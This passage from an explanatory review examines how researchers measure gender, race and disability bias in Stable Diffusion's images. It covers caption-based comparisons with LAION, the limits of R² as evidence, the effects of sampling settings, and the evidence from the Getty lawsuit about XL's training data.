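People from the same community can also want different things. Some South Asian participants hoped that image generators would bring folk art to a wider audience. Others feared that cheap imitations would harm the artists, and one wondered whether it would be better to "just opt out". Mack and colleagues also report tensions among their disabled participants. One suggestion from this group was to show several different people for each prompt, which avoids choosing one correct picture.

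Researchers usually choose the prompts as well. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) instead asked 21 people with disabilities or health conditions to write and edit their own. This is closer to ordinary use, but the results are harder to compare because each person tests something different.

### Labelling identity from appearance

To find out whether Stable Diffusion shows too few non-binary or disabled people, researchers would need to know how many appear in its training data. Labels based on appearance cannot establish this, because whether someone is non-binary, bisexual, deaf or Dalit usually can't be reliably seen in a photograph. A classifier trained to find such people would have to rely on signs such as androgynous clothes, rainbow flags or hearing aids, and would miss everyone without them. Using it to score generated images would also reward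 stereotypes, since adding more flags could raise the score.

Studies of disability have a similar problem. Tian's team left disabilities without visible signs out of its similarity test, and Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities, although cognitive disabilities are the most common kind among US adults. In an experiment with 103 people, Mack, Jiang and colleagues asked how likely participants would be to use various DALL·E 3 images in a presentation about disability. Many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype for that reason. A short lesson about stereotypes made participants less likely to choose stereotyped images.

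Researchers can use captions to count non-binary, disabled and stigmatised people in LAION without guessing identity from appearance, but this finds only people whose captions mention their identity. Pornographic sites and the CLIP filter, which removed images that matched their captions poorly, have probably skewed those mentions. The share of these groups in LAION is therefore largely unknown, and so is whether Stable Diffusion under-represents them relative to its training data.

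Asking the people in the photographs would be more accurate, but it is impossible for billions of images collected without their knowledge. It could also be dangerous. Some respondents to the survey by Ungless and colleagues feared that a labelled collection could be used to train a "trans recognition system". Because of this risk, the researchers shared even their generated images only on request.

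Wilson and colleagues measured skin tone instead of using race labels. This makes their results less open to dispute, but perceived race cannot be determined from skin tone, a limitation that also applies to Bloomberg's portraits.

A newer approach lets communities choose the examples. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three disability organisations each assembled and annotated 400 images. One organisation represents blind people and people with low vision, another represents people with dwarfism in richer countries, and the third represents people with dwarfism in poorer countries. Such collections can record how a community wants to be depicted, but they cannot show how many of its members appear in LAION.

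## How much of the output bias the training data explains

Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws almost no women when prompted for an engineer. The model may have copied a shortage of women in its training images, or it may have made the shortage worse, which is called bias amplification. Amplification is puzzling because models are trained to match their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested for it in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using versions 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on a dataset that outsiders could search.

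### Engineers in the captions and in the pictures

The researchers chose 62 occupations and wrote four prompts for each. For engineers, these were "a photo of the face of an engineer", "a portrait photo of an engineer", "a photo of an engineer smiling" and "a photo of an engineer at work". They generated 500 images per prompt with each version. For comparison, they searched LAION-2B-en for captions containing each occupation and randomly selected 500 of the matching images.

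In both sets, software discarded pictures that did not show exactly one face. CLIP then labelled perceived gender, and the researchers kept only labels with a probability of at least 90%. Seven people also labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP matched their majority label on 98% of those.

If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification for an occupation is

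$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

A positive result means that the generated images are further from an even split than the training images are.

The paper's first example is engineers. Women appear in 25% of all the matching training images and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But among the training images whose captions do not state a gender, women also appear in only 10%, so there is no amplification relative to that subset.

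These round figures work better as an illustration than as a description of version 1.4. In the paper's detailed results, women make up 20.6% of the training images for "engineer" and between 0% and 2.6% of version 1.4's output, depending on the prompt, with an average of 1%. If the 10% figure for captions that don't mention gender is right, version 1.4 still amplifies the bias by 9 percentage points. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the round figures, using the fall from 25% to 10% as its example when it defines amplification bias, and does not mention the captions there.

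### Why captions point out women mechanics

Captions tend to mention a person's gender when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues counted a caption in the training data as indicating gender if it contained a word such as "woman", a pronoun, or a first name that software could match to a gender. By this definition, 59.5% of the captions across all occupations indicate gender. The share is 68% for female mechanics and 30% for male mechanics. Female indicators were rarer in occupations where more of the pictures showed women (a correlation of −0.46).

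Women appear in 17.6% of the training images for the word "mechanic", so a typical 1,000 would show 176 women and 824 men. Removing the images whose captions indicate gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, which lowers the female share to 9%.

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't specify gender, so in theory the model should draw the same mix of people as the training images whose captions also don't specify it. Captions such as "female mechanic" mostly affect what the model draws when a prompt asks for a female mechanic. Comparing the output with all the mechanic images therefore attributes to the model a difference that comes from how people wrote the captions.

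### Fairer comparisons

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A random sample of "president" captions mentions the heads of a charity, a cricket board and a basketball team, while the prompt makes Stable Diffusion draw a national leader, often an American one. To find more comparable images, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and picked the 500 captions closest to each prompt. For "president", most of these described national leaders.

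The table shows version 1.4's amplification in percentage points, averaged over occupations.

| Training images used for comparison | All four prompts | "Photo of the face" | "Portrait photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that do not indicate gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions that do not indicate gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

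Amplification is about two-thirds smaller in the fairest comparison than in the original one. The drop is similar for version 1.5, from 12.07 to 3.59 points. In version 1.4, chance could explain the remaining amplification for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work". For those two, either the model amplifies some biases or the captions still differ from the prompts in ways the researchers did not correct for.

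All of these averages are hard to interpret because Seshadri and colleagues left out every occupation in which the majority gender switched between the training images and the output. For the "face" prompt, that excludes 14 of the 62 occupations in the first row. Women appear in 30% of the training images for "surgeon" but 82% of the generated ones, and the figures for "writer" are 30% and 73%. Surgical masks may have confused the gender classifier, but that would not explain the shift for "writer". For "supervisor", the share of women fell from 65% to 18%.

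The researchers exclude these cases because a reversal does not fit their definition of amplification. But a reversal is also evidence against the idea that the model exaggerates any skew in its training data. Counting each reversal as a shift away from the data's skew lowers the average amplification, calculated from the published percentages, from 10.24 points to about 1 for the "face" prompt and from 17.57 to about 6 for "portrait". The model still does not copy its data closely. For the "face" prompt, the share of women in the output differs from the share in the training images by an average of 16 points, but the differences go both ways and nearly cancel out.

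The results also vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. In version 1.4, women make up 9% of the attorneys generated from "portrait photo" prompts and 65% of those generated from "at work" prompts.

### Training captions as prompts

In a final test, the researchers removed the mismatch between captions and prompts altogether. They used the original random sample of training captions as prompts, generated ten images for each, and compared these with the training images the captions came from. The average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points.

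Much of that success is trivial, because more than half of the captions indicate gender, and for those the model drew the right gender 98% of the time. The captions without gender indicators are a better test, and for them the amplification was 2.05 points. Some of these still strongly imply a gender without using a gender word, such as one that describes a "muscular bearded athlete".

For the same reason, the test is a weak check on guidance, the step that exaggerates the effect of a prompt. If a caption already makes the model 99% likely to generate a man, guidance can hardly raise that likelihood further. Guidance could therefore have little effect on detailed captions and still add to the skew for "a photo of an engineer", which doesn't specify gender.

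The test shows that version 1.4 follows its training data well when people write prompts the way website owners write captions, but few people write prompts that way.

### Whether the cause matters to users

Knowing that caption writers caused the bias doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and sees only men. Matching the training data doesn't justify a model's bias either, since the data can itself be biased, as Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

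For some purposes, the most relevant comparison is the simple one between training images and generated images, without adjusting for captions. Suppose a careers website replaces its stock photographs of engineers with generated ones. If the old photographs resembled LAION's, about a fifth of them showed women. Almost none of the images generated with version 1.4 would, so visitors would see fewer women than before, however the training images were captioned.

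How developers should fix the bias depends on its cause. They would need to change how they train the model if it exaggerated its data during training, but they could rewrite the captions if those are responsible. Seshadri and colleagues suggest making captions resemble the prompts people actually use. If captions mentioned gender equally often for men and women, about 18% of the pictures captioned "mechanic" with no mention of gender would show women, instead of 9%. That would remove the distortion from the captions, but most of the pictures would still show men.

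### Predicting the gender skew of thousands of words

Sixty-two occupations are a small part of what people ask image generators for. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* extends the comparison to thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", along with adjectives. For each word, Girrbach and colleagues took the images whose captions contained it, used gender labels to keep those showing only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

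The researchers then gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per word from each version, or 742,000 images for all 3,710 words. An image was usable if it showed exactly one person whose gender a separate AI model could label. For the comparison, they used only words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words from the larger of their two lists and 356 from the smaller.

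Plotting the share of women in the output against the share in the data gives a cloud of points, one for each word. The researchers drew the straight line that fits the cloud best and measured the fit with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y$ is the share of women in the images generated for a word, $\hat y$ is the share that the line predicts from the data, and $\bar y$ is the average of $y$ over all words. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. $R^2$ was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

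This is good evidence that words which accompany women in LAION tend to produce images of women in Stable Diffusion. The predictions for single words are much less exact. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the typical error is still 60% as large as the spread between words. If the share of women varied from word to word with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the line's predictions would typically be off by 18 points.

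#### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues write that the data linearly predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP models. This figure is an $R^2$, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, so it does not mean that the data causes two-thirds of the bias and the model adds the rest. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, all the points would still lie on a straight line, and $R^2$ would be 1 despite severe amplification. It would also be 1 if the share of women in the model's images were 20 percentage points lower than in the data for every word. Detecting amplification requires checking the slope and position of the line as well as the fit.

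The unexplained 36% does not measure amplification either. Part of it is noise, because the classifiers make mistakes and some words have only about 100 captions. Part may come from captions that mention gender. The researchers did not remove these, so their comparison has the same flaw as the first row of the table for occupations. Repeating the regression without these captions would show how much of the 36% they account for.

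A correlation also does not prove that LAION's images caused the skew. Stable Diffusion 1.x encodes prompts with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a different collection of web images. If "sailor" mostly appears with images of men in both collections, the association could have come from either one.

The choice of words also affects the fit. Any words that specify a gender, such as "bride", would raise $R^2$ without revealing a stereotype. In the same researchers' tests of CLIP, the fit was worse for the list with more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people.

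Neither version of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-400M itself. Girrbach and colleagues used it as a stand-in because they had labelled it and expected words to have similar associations in LAION-5B. That assumption is reasonable for common words but less certain for version 1.4, which was trained further on images that scored well for beauty. The fit hardly changed between 1.1 and 1.4, which suggests that this extra training left the ranking of words much the same. It could still have raised or lowered the share of women by the same amount for all words, a shift that would not change $R^2$.

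The researchers also tried to predict racial bias, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. If a group makes up 3% of the people in a dataset, a word with 100 captions would have about three images of that group. A link between the racial make-up of the data and the output is plausible, but nobody has measured it on this scale.

### Indirect associations and the text encoder

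Counting how often a word accompanies women misses indirect links through other words. Suppose few captions contain "welder", but many of those also mention a helmet, and captions with "helmet" mostly accompany images of men. A model could then draw welders as men partly because of what it learned about helmets. Girrbach and colleagues leave such links to future work. They did test a curve in place of a straight line, but it raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, so the straight-line assumption is not the main reason the fit leaves some of the bias unexplained.

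Seshadri and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the remaining amplification comes from the text encoder, CLIP, whose training data is not public.

*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* reports separate audits of LAION-5B, CLIP and Stable Diffusion's output. In CLIP's vectors, pictures of men were closer to science, engineering and careers, while pictures of women were closer to the arts, caregiving and family. The differences were about 0.6 standard deviations between men and women and 1.0 to 1.6 between white men and Black women, though the evidence for the larger differences is weaker. The paper describes all six results as highly significant, although one of the three for white men and Black women has a p-value of 0.1.

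The test shows that CLIP has such associations, but not that they affect the generated images, because it compares images with images and Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. A direct experiment would train the same network twice on the same images, changing only the text encoder.

### Sampling settings

The settings used to generate an image can change who appears in it, even if the model is not retrained. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied these settings in *How I Met Your Bias*. They worked mainly with small models they had trained on deliberately skewed data, so they knew exactly how strong the original bias was. In one dataset, each handwritten digit usually had its own background colour. In another, most of the young faces were female and most of the old ones male.

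Stronger guidance made the small models more biased. Their output was less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed with strong guidance. This agrees with the arithmetic for guidance. But in an experiment with ten digits and very strong guidance, most of the colours became more dominant while the grey background that belonged to the digit 9 disappeared. Guidance pushes an image away from the average of everything the model can draw, and the average of all the colours was grey. Guidance therefore favours traits that set the prompt apart from the rest of the data, not simply the most common trait for that prompt.

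For Stable Diffusion, the researchers varied the number of steps version 2.1 takes to remove noise, from 6 to 250, rather than guidance. They used a single prompt, "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. Each setting had between 673 and more than 7,000 images, too many for chance to explain the whole range.

The number of steps has a real effect, but it is small compared with the effect of the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues found that in version 1.4, women make up 8% of lawyers in a "portrait photo" and 48% of lawyers "at work", a difference of 40 points, compared with less than 4 from the number of steps. The portrait wording also leaves little room for the share of men to rise, so the number of steps might matter more for a prompt with a more even balance, but Roos and colleagues tested no other prompt.

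It is unclear why the number of steps matters. The researchers suggest that random noise added during sampling makes the image more likely to drift towards the common type. This fits the results from their small models with continuous noise levels, where the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered even when the sampler added none. They also suggest that taking only a few steps causes numerical errors that lead to rarer images, which fits the Stable Diffusion result better. Poor image quality at six steps could also have caused the AI model to mislabel gender, though the researchers discarded pictures without a clear face.

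The experiment cannot show whether any of the settings amplified the bias in LAION, because there is no estimate of the share of men among lawyers in the dataset. Roos and colleagues did not make one because the mismatch between captions and prompts makes a fair figure hard to obtain. They propose choosing sampling settings as an easy way to reduce bias, but accept that this will not remove it. Even with the best setting, about 95% of the generated lawyers were men.

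### Comparing XL with a sample of LAION

AlDahoul and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL's 10,000 images of "a person" with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, using the same classifier for both. White people made up 47% of the generated images and 63% of the LAION faces. Men made up 65% of the generated images, while the LAION faces were evenly split between men and women. The researchers conclude that the training data cannot fully explain the model's biases, and that the model makes some of them worse.

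Only the gender result supports the second claim. Compared with an equal split among six racial groups, white people are over-represented by 46 percentage points in the LAION sample and by 30 in XL's images, so XL reduces the racial skew.

The result for gender depends on how the researchers chose the faces. They randomly drew 172,923 images from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B and kept those with at least one of the keywords "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man". They cropped each face and discarded any smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.

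Two of the five keywords specify a gender. If captions with "woman" are about as common as captions with "man", these two keywords will pull the sample towards an even split, whatever the balance in the rest of the dataset. The count of faces from the English part of Re-LAION-5B, which did not select images by keyword, put the male share at about 57%. Using that figure, the gap between XL and its supposed training data shrinks from 15 percentage points to 8.

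The comparison also has the same problem as the "engineer" example. The prompt was "a photo of a person", so the fairest comparison would be with training images whose captions use "person" and do not mention gender. AlDahoul and colleagues do not report a separate figure for these images.

#### Whether XL learned from LAION

AlDahoul and colleagues assume that Stable Diffusion XL was trained on LAION-5B, but its developers, Podell and colleagues, mention only an "internal dataset". Better evidence comes from a London lawsuit in which the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of infringing its copyright and trade marks. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), records that both sides agreed that all versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on "various subsets of the LAION-5B dataset". The versions at issue included XL,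 but not 3 or 3.5.

"Common ground" means that neither side disputed the point, so the court did not have to examine it. Stability AI had little reason to concede it if it were false, so XL was very likely trained at least partly on LAION. However, the judgment does not identify which subset of LAION XL was trained on or rule out other sources. The judge also noted that an image's presence in the original dataset does not prove that a model was trained on it, because the developers filtered the dataset first.

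The high-resolution sample matches XL's data poorly. Podell and colleagues report that 39% of the images in XL's first training stage had a side shorter than 256 pixels. They kept these images and gave the network each image's original size as an input, so that it would not learn to draw blurry images. A high-resolution sample would contain none of these small images. If small images show different people from large ones, for instance because many come from older websites or online shops, the sample misses part of what XL learned from.

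Researchers would need to repeat the caption comparison on XL's real training images to settle whether the model amplifies bias, but Stability AI has not published a list of those images.
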